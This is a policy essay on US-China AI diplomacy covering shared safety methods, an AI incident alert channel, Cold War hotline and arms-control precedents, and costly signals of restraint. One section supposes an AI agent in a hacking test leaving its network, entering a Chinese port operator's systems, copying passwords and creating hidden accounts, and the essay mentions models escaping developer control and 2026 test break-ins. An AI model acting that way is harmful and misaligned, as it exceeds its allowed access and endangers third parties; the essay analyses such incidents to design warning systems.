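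Safeguards vary the most in how risky they are to share. Countries already agree on encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret, and Bucknall and colleagues think they could do the same to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Sharing a working filter for dangerous questions is riskier, because anyone who has a copy can practise getting past it. Methods that make models obedient are even harder to share safely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly, and RAND notes that the method can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. RAND also notes that research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

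Discussing regulatory practice reveals the least about dangerous capabilities. *Topics for Track IIs*, a guide for organisers of unofficial talks from the American AI policy institute IAPS, lists lessons from national regulation among the subjects experts can discuss without leaking secrets. China has more to teach in this area. Sheehan credits it with the world's most detailed AI rules, including compulsory registration and testing of models, labels on AI-generated content and strict rules for companion chatbots, and he says they did not dramatically slow innovation. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still only discussing such a requirement.

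The political danger in this last exchange is that officials who meet to compare model registries could end up comparing methods of surveillance. Sheehan acknowledges that China's early rules were meant to protect its control of information. Werbach sees the two governments moving closer on official use of facial recognition and personal data, and suggests that their police forces might share information.

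Scientists in the two countries already share a lot without their governments' help. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and since 2017 China has been the main foreign partner for Americans in AI safety research. Official talks would therefore add the most on unpublished matters, such as tests of unreleased models and intelligence about attackers, which are also the riskiest to share.

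### A technique that is 25 per cent safer

To illustrate which techniques to share, Sheehan writes that if one made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The two percentages aren't enough to decide whether to share a technique, even though his conclusion sounds obviously right.

Suppose accidents with Chinese AI would do Americans 100 units of expected harm, and sharing the technique would prevent 25 of those units. Sharing would be worthwhile unless the 2 per cent gain in Chinese capability harmed Americans by more than 25 units. If most of the harm from accidents stayed inside China and only 10 units reached Americans, the technique would spare them just 2.5 units, and a modest military or commercial loss could outweigh that benefit. The best methods to share are therefore those that guard against dangers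 that spread across borders, such as engineered diseases or AI that escapes its developers' control.

If AI capability doubled every year, a technique that added 2 per cent would be worth about ten days of progress, which is little to a country that leads by six months or more. If their effects compounded, ten such techniques would be worth about three and a half months, but they would also cut the danger by 94 per cent. These figures overstate how much sharing would shrink the lead, since Chinese researchers would discover some of the techniques anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that even a lead of months could matter a great deal if AI progress speeds up sharply.

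People can also take more risks with technology when it is safer. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which might encourage Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously". In Sheehan's example, a safety method cuts the accident rate by a quarter, but if the Chinese army used the system a third more often because it seemed safer, the expected number of accidents would return to its original level. A method that makes a system follow orders more reliably prevents accidents but also makes the system a better weapon. An American official should be much more willing to share a way of detecting escaped AI than a way of making cyberweapons reliable.

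No tester can measure safety this precisely. A filter might block 25 per cent more dangerous requests without making a catastrophe 25 per cent less likely. Sheehan's numbers are most useful as a reminder to estimate both effects before sharing anything. Where a direct technical exchange looks too risky, he proposes that the two sides discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

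In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on research by Jeffrey Ding, give two reasons why this worked. Both countries clearly gained from preventing an unauthorised launch, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safeguards are seldom as easy to explain without revealing how the systems they protect work.

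RAND adds that American and Soviet experts already had a history of dealing with one another. The lack of such a history hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. American officials also worried that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch. RAND concludes that the United States should get to know Chinese AI experts now, mainly by discussing subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, so that closer cooperation is possible if needed.

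*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the two countries worked together on nuclear science, power and civil safety after the diplomatic opening of the early 1970s. China was a latecomer and eager to learn, while the United States led in every field. Contacts between the two countries' weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American accusations of Chinese spying. In AI the two countries are much closer to equal, and Sheehan expects that some future breakthroughs in testing and safety may come from China. That would give Americans more to gain from an exchange than they had in nuclear science, but the suspicion of spying is at least as strong. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor in May 2026 that he would be "very wary" of an AI channel because he thought it would probably lead to intellectual property theft.

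### Who went to Geneva

At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States had sent a team of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China had sent political and foreign policy officials.

The mismatch probably explains only part of the failure. Chhabra and Center were policy officials who specialised in technology. China also had good reason to bring up American technology restrictions whoever attended, and it may have chosen diplomats because it wanted to discuss diplomacy. Better-matched teams would still have had different aims.

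MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts. In July they reported a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership. Triolo thought such seniority would help only if both sides also brought people who understood AI and cyber operations. In September, the two countries' trade negotiators, Bessent and He, took charge instead. They can get decisions made, but they can't judge a test for biological risks, so they would need to leave much of the meeting to specialists. The specialists could come from the American government's AI testing centre and from the body that Werbach says China set up in 2025 as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

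The specialists would also need to meet often enough to know one another. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren looked at earlier channels between the two countries, including one for military encounters at sea. They found that such talks can last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them.

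### Whether to bargain over chips

A narrow agenda would leave out controls on American chips, the subject China cares about most. Loosening them is among Xi's main requests, and some people see the AI Dialogue as a natural place to discuss it.

Sheehan firmly opposes trading chips for promises about safety. He argues that safety is a complex problem that keeps changing, so a government that works on it only as a half-hearted concession will fail. If Chinese officials want only that trade, he thinks the Americans should walk away. McGuire wants tighter chip controls but would keep them out of the dialogue, since he thinks even further tightening need not prevent cooperation on safety. MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI in other ways, such as pressing China to stop publishing open models. The Trump administration encourages open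 models at home, so such pressure would give Beijing good reason to doubt Washington's motives.

The reason for doing safety work in parallel also counts against offering China chips in exchange for it. If China reduces AI risks because they threaten China, a threat to stop unless it gets more chips is hard to believe, because stopping would hurt China first. Such a bargain might also give China a reason to delay safeguards until it receives chips for them.

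One argument for including chips is that if Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to stop China's development, it will naturally suspect American safety advice. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach could lead to conflict and is undoing progress towards a global framework for AI safety. Chip shortages may also affect safety directly, because researchers who test models compete for computing power with colleagues who build them. China can also credibly refuse to share what it learns about safety, even though it can't credibly threaten to neglect its own. If Washington wants that information, excluding chips means giving up the best incentive it can offer.

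The case for keeping chips out of negotiations is stronger for an exchange of methods than for a limit on AI development. An exchange requires little from each side and benefits both, so neither should need a concession in return. A limit would require real sacrifices, and China could reasonably ask for something in return.

Safety talks cannot realistically be kept completely separate from export controls while the same officials handle both. These officials did keep them apart in New York in September, when they discussed the proposed alert system but left out export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Continuing technical meetings after Washington announces new controls would be harder. The two governments could agree in advance that a dispute over chips would not cancel those meetings.

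### Chinese access to Claude Mythos

A similar dispute concerns access to the models themselves. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released to the public. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by July the scheme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

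The American government then made some of these decisions itself. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards against dangerous cyber and biological questions. Three days later the government restricted foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

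The best argument for giving Chinese defenders access to Mythos is that their security weaknesses endanger other people. Chinese hospitals and power companies run some of the same software as American ones, and criminals who take over badly protected Chinese computers can use them to attack targets elsewhere. Refusing access may also strengthen the case in China for building a rival to Mythos as quickly as possible.

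But nobody can share a model like Mythos for defence alone, because a flaw it finds in a Chinese hospital's software may also exist in American hospitals. Chinese developers could also distil the model. Refusing access gives American defenders time to repair their systems before Chinese developers build something comparable, perhaps within a year. MacCarthy and Schonander concede that access might help China's cyber defences, but they would keep it off the agenda because it is, in Triolo's phrase, "politically radioactive" in Washington.

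China might not want the model on American terms anyway. MacCarthy reported in July that Chinese authorities had long tolerated the use of American models through foreign intermediaries but were now telling people to uninstall Anthropic's. The authorities said security flaws allowed the United States to monitor users. A Chinese power company would have to show an American model its code, and perhaps details of its network, and would reasonably wonder who else could see them.

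Sharing the repairs would avoid many of these problems. When Glasswing members fix widely used software, Chinese users can get the fix through an ordinary update. Members could also examine Chinese open-source software, which anyone can read, and report flaws to its maintainers. This would leave out software whose code is secret. Under China's two-day reporting rule, the industry ministry might also hear of a flaw before hospitals had installed the repair. Still, Chinese defenders would get some of the benefit of Mythos without Washington having to hand over the model.

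### The objection about speed

None of these exchanges would slow AI development. The AI Dialogue includes no commitment to slow it, and Sheehan expects both countries to keep advancing the technology. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged the two governments to share their fears of losing control of AI and to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development.

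Sharing methods may not be enough for safety research to keep up if new models arrive quickly. Suppose researchers need 12 months to learn how to make a generation of models safe, but a new generation arrives every six months. If exchanging methods made their work 25 per cent faster, they would still need almost ten months. Even if the two countries had equally good researchers who divided the work perfectly, they would need six months and only just keep up.

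Better safety methods could encourage a race, since a lower risk of catastrophe makes racing alone more tempting. Separate safety work could have this effect if it made AI seem safe enough to rush but did not ease the rivalry.

Defenders of the approach can reply that good tests may give governments their own reasons to slow down. If American and Chinese experts used the same test and both found that new models were escaping human control, each government would learn this from people it trusted and know that the other had learned it too. Even if both governments had preferred to race before, each could then become willing to hold back if the other did.

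The response to Mythos partly supports this. A demonstration of what the model could do helped bring a reluctant American administration into talks with China and led it to impose controls within weeks. But those controls only limited who could use the model and didn't stop anyone from building a stronger one.

Sheehan admits that parallel work may not be enough, and that the two countries would then need to adapt quickly. They could prepare by asking each other what test result would make them halt a project. Neither government would have to promise anything, but a vague answer would suggest that the government giving it had no plan for stopping.

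## Warning each other of AI incidents

A government that finds a foreign AI system inside one of its power companies must decide quickly whether another state is attacking it, so it can't wait for the next meeting of experts. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such incidents. Using it would be harder than exchanging test methods, because a government might have to admit a failure to its rival before it understood the damage. But neither country would have to slow its AI development.

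Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step, without enforcement or verification, that lowers the chance of one side misreading the other.

### What the two governments agreed

Each government described the channel in about one sentence. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), was "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The two phrases probably cover the same systems, but "AI-related" is looser and might fit a faked video of a general better than "SI incident" does.

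Both texts also leave out the original American proposal's limit to AI incidents that threaten national security. US officials had suggested alerts for such incidents days before the summit, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Either the two governments agreed on something broader or they put off deciding which incidents to cover.

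Bessent added on 10 November that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Taken literally, this would not cover a Chinese gang's use of an American model against a Chinese hospital, unless Washington counted the model as its own. China's public summary listed neither prompt warnings nor the exchange on pre-release testing that Bessent also expected.

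As of 17 November, EconoTimes found no public statement of how serious an incident must be, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Chinese officials knew about these gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the negotiations who said that time had been very short in September and that they expected to take up specifics in November. The article said the talks should settle which events to report, how fast, what information to share and what should happen to a side that fails to report. Penalizing a failure to report would make a voluntary channel mandatory, and no American official has publicly offered that.

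There is no public sign that the channel is working yet. On 18 November, the day before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Al-Sayed (2026) wrote in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the governments still needed a mechanism to put it into practice. Xinhua did not mention the channel in its account of the meeting. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) listed better communication about AI risks among the results of the earlier summits. By early December, neither government had announced that the channel was open or that anyone had tested it. They may have opened it without announcing it, but a company that needed to report an accident would not know whom to contact.

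### Four Cold War precedents

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct line the following June. They used teleprinters because written messages gave translators time and made mishearing less likely. Operators tested the link around the clock.

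The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the aircraft were going and why, so that Soviet commanders would not have to guess. An AI alert would have much the same purpose. But a fast channel can also speed up a crisis. Two days after Johnson's message, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action.

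Before the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, American and Soviet ships and aircraft had harassed each other for years and sometimes collided. The agreement banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, set common signals and had the two navies meet every year to review recent incidents. Dangerous encounters became much rarer, and the meetings continued through the tense early 1980s. The agreement did not end deliberate confrontation, and in 1988 two Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American ones in the Black Sea. The annual meetings are probably the part most worth copying, because officers who feared the same collisions could settle most cases without involving their political leaders.

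The closest legal model is a convention on early notification that followed a civilian nuclear accident. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Within five months governments had negotiated the convention, which requires a country that has a nuclear accident to promptly tell any state the radiation may reach what happened, where and when, and to send updates as it learns more. China and the United States both joined, so each has already accepted a duty to warn about reactor accidents like the one an AI channel would need.

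The convention sets no penalty for failing to report an accident, which is an important weakness. In 2017 monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which most investigators traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied responsibility and never reported an accident. The convention also lets countries choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and they would probably insist on the same choice for accidents with military AI.

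Washington and Moscow set up a fourth channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, in 1987. Staff on each side exchange notices under arms control treaties at any hour, using standard forms. Al-Sayed thinks agreeing on similar forms for AI would make Washington and Beijing work out technical and organisational questions they have so far avoided. But the centres report on weapons that governments own, while frontier AI is run by private companies. Some of the break-ins by AI models in 2026 became known only because the developers reported them.

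### Calls between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders have had a hotline since 1998, and their armed forces agreed that same year to hold regular talks on safety at sea. Neither arrangement helped much when a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan island on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission.

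The two countries then added more measures, including a defence telephone link in 2008 and rules for military encounters in 2014. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests about malicious cyber activity, with a hotline for unresolved cases. This agreement was the closest forerunner of the AI channel, but the ministerial talks it depended on lapsed after 2017.

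In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said the American action had not created a suitable atmosphere for talks. The telephone link was working, so a better one would have made no difference.

Beijing has often treated military contact as a benefit of good relations and withdrawn it when relations worsen, which is when Washington most wants it. Some Chinese strategists also fear that a dependable crisis line would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast. But China does sometimes answer. In October 2020 General Li Zuocheng took a call from Mark Milley, the top American general, who called because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack. Milley told him that none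 was coming.

The governments promised in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They should keep the AI channel separate from the military one, so that a dispute over Taiwan or a surveillance balloon doesn't close both channels.

### Eight design choices

The United States and China would first need to agree on what counts as an incident. Nuclear regulators use a scale from 0 to 7 and expect countries to report anything at level 2 or above within 24 hours. An AI scale could start from effects in the other country, because two governments can agree more easily on whether a model entered a network than on whether its developer had "lost control". A model would qualify if it had entered or damaged foreign systems, or copied data from them, without permission. So would a model that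 had escaped its developer's control and was capable of doing any of these things. Failures that never left a test network could remain a domestic matter.

The reporting deadline has to apply to companies as well as governments. Under a California law signed in 2025, frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. The Chinese government could therefore hear from the victim long before the US government hears from the developer. A workable rule might give a developer four hours from the time it has good reason to think its model has reached a foreign system, and its government one more hour to send the alert.

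The first alert needs to cover only what happened, when, whether it is still going on, what the other side should do, and what the sender doesn't yet know. The form should allow blanks, because a government that waits until it can fill in every box will miss the deadline.

Authenticating alerts matters more than it did when Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, because AI can now forge a minister's voice. The two sides could exchange codes in advance and confirm each alert over a second line. The codes would show that an alert came from the other government but not that it was true, so the sender should also include details that the recipient can check against its own records, such as the addresses of the servers the model used.

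The channel also needs technical contacts who can read a network log. Duty officers at each country's cyber emergency centre could handle the messages, and every frontier laboratory could keep an engineer on call. OpenAI has asked governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Direct contact between a developer and a foreign victim would be faster, but neither government is likely to allow it without supervision.

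A warning could be followed by an acknowledgement within an hour, an update after 24 hours and a closing report within 30 days. Each side should also be able to ask about an event it can't explain, because the country responsible may not know about it.

The 1986 convention lets a government mark information as confidential, and an AI agreement could allow the same. The recipient would still have to tell the victim enough to repair its systems. Al-Sayed worries that a channel between governments could hide failures that developers should answer for, so the two sides might publish a short version of each closing report after repairs are finished.

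The people who run the channel need regular drills. A monthly test message would reveal a wrong number or an absent translator, and both sides could rehearse a whole incident in a larger exercise twice a year. Operators would have to label every drill clearly, in both languages.

### An AI agent in a Chinese port

Models from several American developers entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026, and one of OpenAI's models also reached non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. Suppose an American developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a network that staff have connected to the internet by mistake. At 02:00 Beijing time, the agent enters the systems of a company that runs cranes at a Chinese port. The company's engineers notice at 04:00 and tell their authorities within the hour. The developer notices at 09:00, stops the agent and informs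 the American government at 11:00. Washington sends its first message to Beijing at noon.

| | First message | 24-hour update | Closing report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | An AI agent in a company test entered the port operator's network; the US government did not order this | It got in through an outdated login page, copied 340 passwords and did not touch the crane controls | Staff had connected the test network to the internet, and the agent treated the port as part of its exercise |
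| Is it over? | The developer has stopped the agent but is still looking for copies | The agent created two hidden accounts, which the message names | An outside investigator found no other copies |
| What the port should do | Block the listed server addresses and keep all records | Close the two accounts and change the passwords | Install the repair for the login page |
| What is still unknown | What the agent copied | Why it left the test network | Whether anyone else used the same flaw |
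| Next step | Engineers speak within two hours; update in 24 hours | Joint call to compare records | The developer lists its new safeguards; the two sides discuss compensation |

Beijing knows about the intrusion for seven hours before it receives the first message. The intruder is using rented American servers and working faster than any person could. The port may also serve naval ships. At 09:00 the intrusion suddenly stops. The developer knows that the accident is over, but a Chinese investigator might conclude that a spy has finished the job and left something behind.

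Silence would be even stronger evidence of an attack once both governments were using the channel reliably. Suppose Chinese investigators put the chance that the intrusion is deliberate at 60 per cent, and believe that Washington promptly reports 80 per cent of accidents and falsely labels 10 per cent of its attacks as accidents. A message calling the intrusion an accident would lower their estimate to 16 per cent, while silence would raise it to 87 per cent. If they believed Washington reported only 20 per cent of accidents, silence would raise it only to 63 per cent, because they would have learned not to expect a message.

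The United States would be silent here because it wouldn't know about the accident. The right to ask would help. If China sent a query at 05:00, the United States could contact every laboratory running such a test, and the developer might stop the agent hours earlier. Even a reply of only "we are checking" would be better than no reply.

Misreading the intrusion could be very dangerous in a crisis. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyberattacks. Al-Sayed also warns that an attack on entangled military or nuclear command systems might lead to nuclear escalation.

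### Unanswered calls, secrets and false alarms

China's refusal to take Austin's call in 2023 suggests that it might ignore the channel when it is needed most. Putting alerts in writing would help, because a written alert can convey a warning even if nobody replies. It would also help to give duty officers standing permission to acknowledge messages, so that they don't have to wait for a political decision. China also has a stronger reason to read a warning about its own port than it had to take Austin's call, since the warning would help it stop the damage. But no design can force a government to answer a query. If Beijing asked about an intrusion that American spies had carried out, Washington would deny it or say nothing, and China would do the same if the roles were reversed.

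Alerts could also reveal secrets. The form can leave out how a model works, and Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. Beijing would still learn from the first message about the port that an American company had an agent able to break in on its own, but the port's records would show much the same thing. An alert about an accident that the victim hadn't noticed would reveal more.

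Legal liability is harder to deal with. The port company could use the closing report to sue the developer, so the developer's lawyers would advise it to admit as little as possible. In American aviation, pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty. The United States could reduce fines for AI developers that report promptly, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. Developers would then have less reason to hide an accident, but they would still fear foreign lawsuits and a falling share price.

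A false alarm might start the crisis that the channel is meant to prevent. In November 1979, a training scenario on American warning computers looked like a mass Soviet missile attack until officers checked radar and satellites and found no attack. Authentication, clear labels for drills and details that the recipient can check would guard against similar mistakes. A severity scale would keep minor reports from burying serious ones. These measures would not help if a true alert leaked. For example, if the Chinese public learned of an American AI in China's ports, it might demand retaliation for an accident that had done little harm.

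Some incidents would also move too fast for any of these deadlines. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports American and Chinese experts' warning that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. A developer probably couldn't find the cause in that time. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a hotline among the experts' proposals, but the experts also want both countries to put nuclear systems off limits to AI.

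## Restraint without inspection

A government that kept AI out of its nuclear command would be giving up a capability that might help in a war. Restraint of this kind is a bigger concession than sending a warning, but a smaller one than accepting a verified limit, because it involves no inspectors. Each side judges the other side's restraint by that side's conduct and published rules, and by whatever its own spies can find out.

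A government can hold back alone to reassure its rival. The United States could bar its cyber forces from deploying AI agents in Chinese power grids, whatever China did. The two countries could instead take matched steps, each going further only if the other followed. Or both could declare the same limit at once, as Biden and Xi did on nuclear weapons in 2024. A country acting alone can start immediately, but it bears the whole risk if its rival takes advantage. Matched steps keep that risk small at each stage. A joint declaration exposes both sides equally, but they have to agree on the wording, which is easiest when it is vague.

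### Osgood's graduated steps

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, worked out a method for matched steps in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought that Washington and Moscow had each come to see everything the other did as hostile, so that even a sincere offer looked like a trick. A single concession would not change that. Osgood proposed a whole series, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction:

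1. The government announces that it will take a series of steps to reduce tension, and explains why.
2. It describes each step in advance, gives a date and invites the rival to do something comparable of its own choosing.
3. It carries out the step on that date, even if the rival has promised nothing. The rival must be able to see the result for itself.
4. It continues for some time without a response, because the rival needs time to decide whether the offer is genuine.
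5. If the rival responds, the next step is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government resists at that point but keeps the offer open.

Throughout, the government keeps enough weapons to retaliate, so no single step puts its survival at risk.

President John F. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others didn't. Within days Khrushchev welcomed the speech and said his country had stopped making strategic bombers. By August the two governments and Britain had signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. These events don't clearly show that Osgood's method works, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders and they had arranged the test-ban talks before Kennedy spoke. The Soviet Union also had little use for more bombers once it had missiles.

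Osgood's third step is the hardest to apply to AI. Soviet instruments could detect an American nuclear test, but China could not observe an American company's decision not to train a model. The early steps would therefore have to be visible to a rival. For example, Washington could publish its rules on AI in missile warning and invite Beijing to publish its own. The method also relies on both sides always being able to retaliate, and a government that feared AI could find its submarines might no longer take even small risks.

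### The nuclear reductions of 1991

The best example of matched steps came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts and a one-year halt to nuclear tests, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, extended the promises in January 1992. The two countries pulled back thousands of weapons without a treaty. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

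Bush's steps made sense for the United States even if Moscow did nothing. His commanders had little use for nuclear artillery once the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and a failed coup in Moscow that August had made Americans afraid of losing track of Soviet warheads. Gorbachev was short of money and wanted better relations. Neither side therefore had to give up much by showing restraint, which is seldom true of AI. The closest parallel would be a use of AI that generals distrust, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons.

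The drawback of this speed was that nobody had the right to count the weapons. American officials later complained that Russia had not completed its reductions, and outside estimates of Russia's remaining tactical warheads still differ by hundreds.

Unilateral restraint has also failed to bring about restraint by the other side. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The 1972 convention that banned such weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Some of the Soviet officials involved assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Nixon's decision still made sense, because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack.

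### Steinberg and O'Hanlon on China

James Steinberg, a deputy secretary of state under Obama, and Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings adapted the idea to China in *Strategic Reassurance and Resolve* (2014). They noted that neither government can know what the other will want in 20 years, so each prepares for the worst, which feeds the security dilemma. Steinberg and O'Hanlon wanted each country to take steps that a state planning aggression would find unattractive.

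They proposed four tools. Restraint means forgoing the weapons that most alarm the other side. Reinforcement means answering the other's restraint in kind, so that restraint is rewarded. Transparency lets each side check its fears against facts. Resilience means being able to absorb a surprise, so that a government doesn't have to react before it understands what has happened. The "resolve" in the title is a clear statement of what each country will fight for, so that the other doesn't mistake restraint for weakness. They suggested, among other things, that China level off its military spending as it neared half the American level, that the United States limit its long-range strike weapons, and that both stop testing weapons that destroy satellites.

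Washington later tried a version of the satellite proposal. In April 2022 it promised to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and invited others to join. China didn't, and that December it voted against a UN resolution calling for the same commitment. Chinese diplomats objected that the promise covered tests of one type of weapon and left the United States free to build others. A rival is likely to suspect restraint that begins after a country has learned what it needs, and China might also suspect an American pause in AI development that came while American models were ahead.

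Resilience is probably the most useful of the four tools for AI, because it works without Chinese cooperation. If American power grids could survive an AI-run cyberattack, a president would face less pressure to retaliate within the hour.

### Promising not to use a decisive lead

Steinberg and O'Hanlon were thinking of two countries that would stay roughly in balance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what the United States could do if AI seemed likely to destroy that balance. China might then attack first, for fear that an American government with overwhelming power would threaten its survival. Patell and Guest call such a threat "trampling", and suggest that the United States show in advance that it would not do this. The policy would give up one use of a lead that the United States might never have, but it would not slow AI development.

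The motive for restraint is selfish, since a war with a nuclear power would probably harm Americans far more than the ability to trample China would benefit them. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war. They address the government even though companies build the AI, partly because foreign governments may not believe that the companies are separate from the state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated the achievements of Google's DeepMind, whose AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, as part of American state power.

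Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. A government that behaves well among equals might behave differently once nobody could stop it. Its intentions could also change, either because voters elect new leaders or because the current ones are tempted by domination once they could achieve it.

Patell and Guest adapt a game from Fearon's work on signalling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side would lose 40 in a preventive war. An aggressive American government would gain 100 from trampling China and a restrained one would gain nothing, while China would lose 100 if trampled. China cannot tell which kind of government it faces.

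One kind of costly signal, "tying hands", sets a penalty for breaking a promise. If an aggressive government would gain 100 by breaking its word, a penalty of 30 would not deter it, because it would still gain 70. The penalty would have to be at least 100. Public anger is unlikely to be a large enough penalty, because American voters may not mind a broken promise to a rival, and foreign governments would have little leverage over a country that dominated them.

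"Sunk costs", which a government pays now whatever it does later, are even less effective. A restrained government would pay up to 40 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 140 because it would then also gain 100 from domination. An aggressive government would therefore pay any sum that a restrained one would, so China learns nothing from the payment. Costs that a government is bound to pay later, such as the upkeep of a base, have the same defect. A deposit that the United States gets back only if it keeps its promise could work, but it would have to be as large as the penalty.

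The problem is easier if China is unsure whether the United States will gain decisive power and how it would use it. With these numbers, China would attack only if it put the chance of being trampled above 40 per cent. Suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States will gain decisive power and an 80 per cent chance that it would then use that power to trample China. The combined chance is 48 per cent, so China attacks. If American measures lower the 80 per cent to 60 per cent, the combined chance falls to 36 per cent and China waits. Partial reassurance can therefore prevent a war even if China still thinks the United States would probably use decisive power to trample it. The reassurance also only needs to last until China expects to catch up.

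Patell and Guest describe several measures that the United States could start now:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. They can't yet make models refuse reliably, though, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training.
- The president could appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint.
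- The Defense Department could end, for AI-derived weapons, the "waived" status that lets it brief only a few members of Congress on its most secret programmes.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike.

The last measure would need careful wording to cover AI-run attacks. An unsuccessful 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-run attack might involve no troops and end the same day. Exceptions for covert action would also need tightening, because a president can now keep some operations secret from most of Congress indefinitely.

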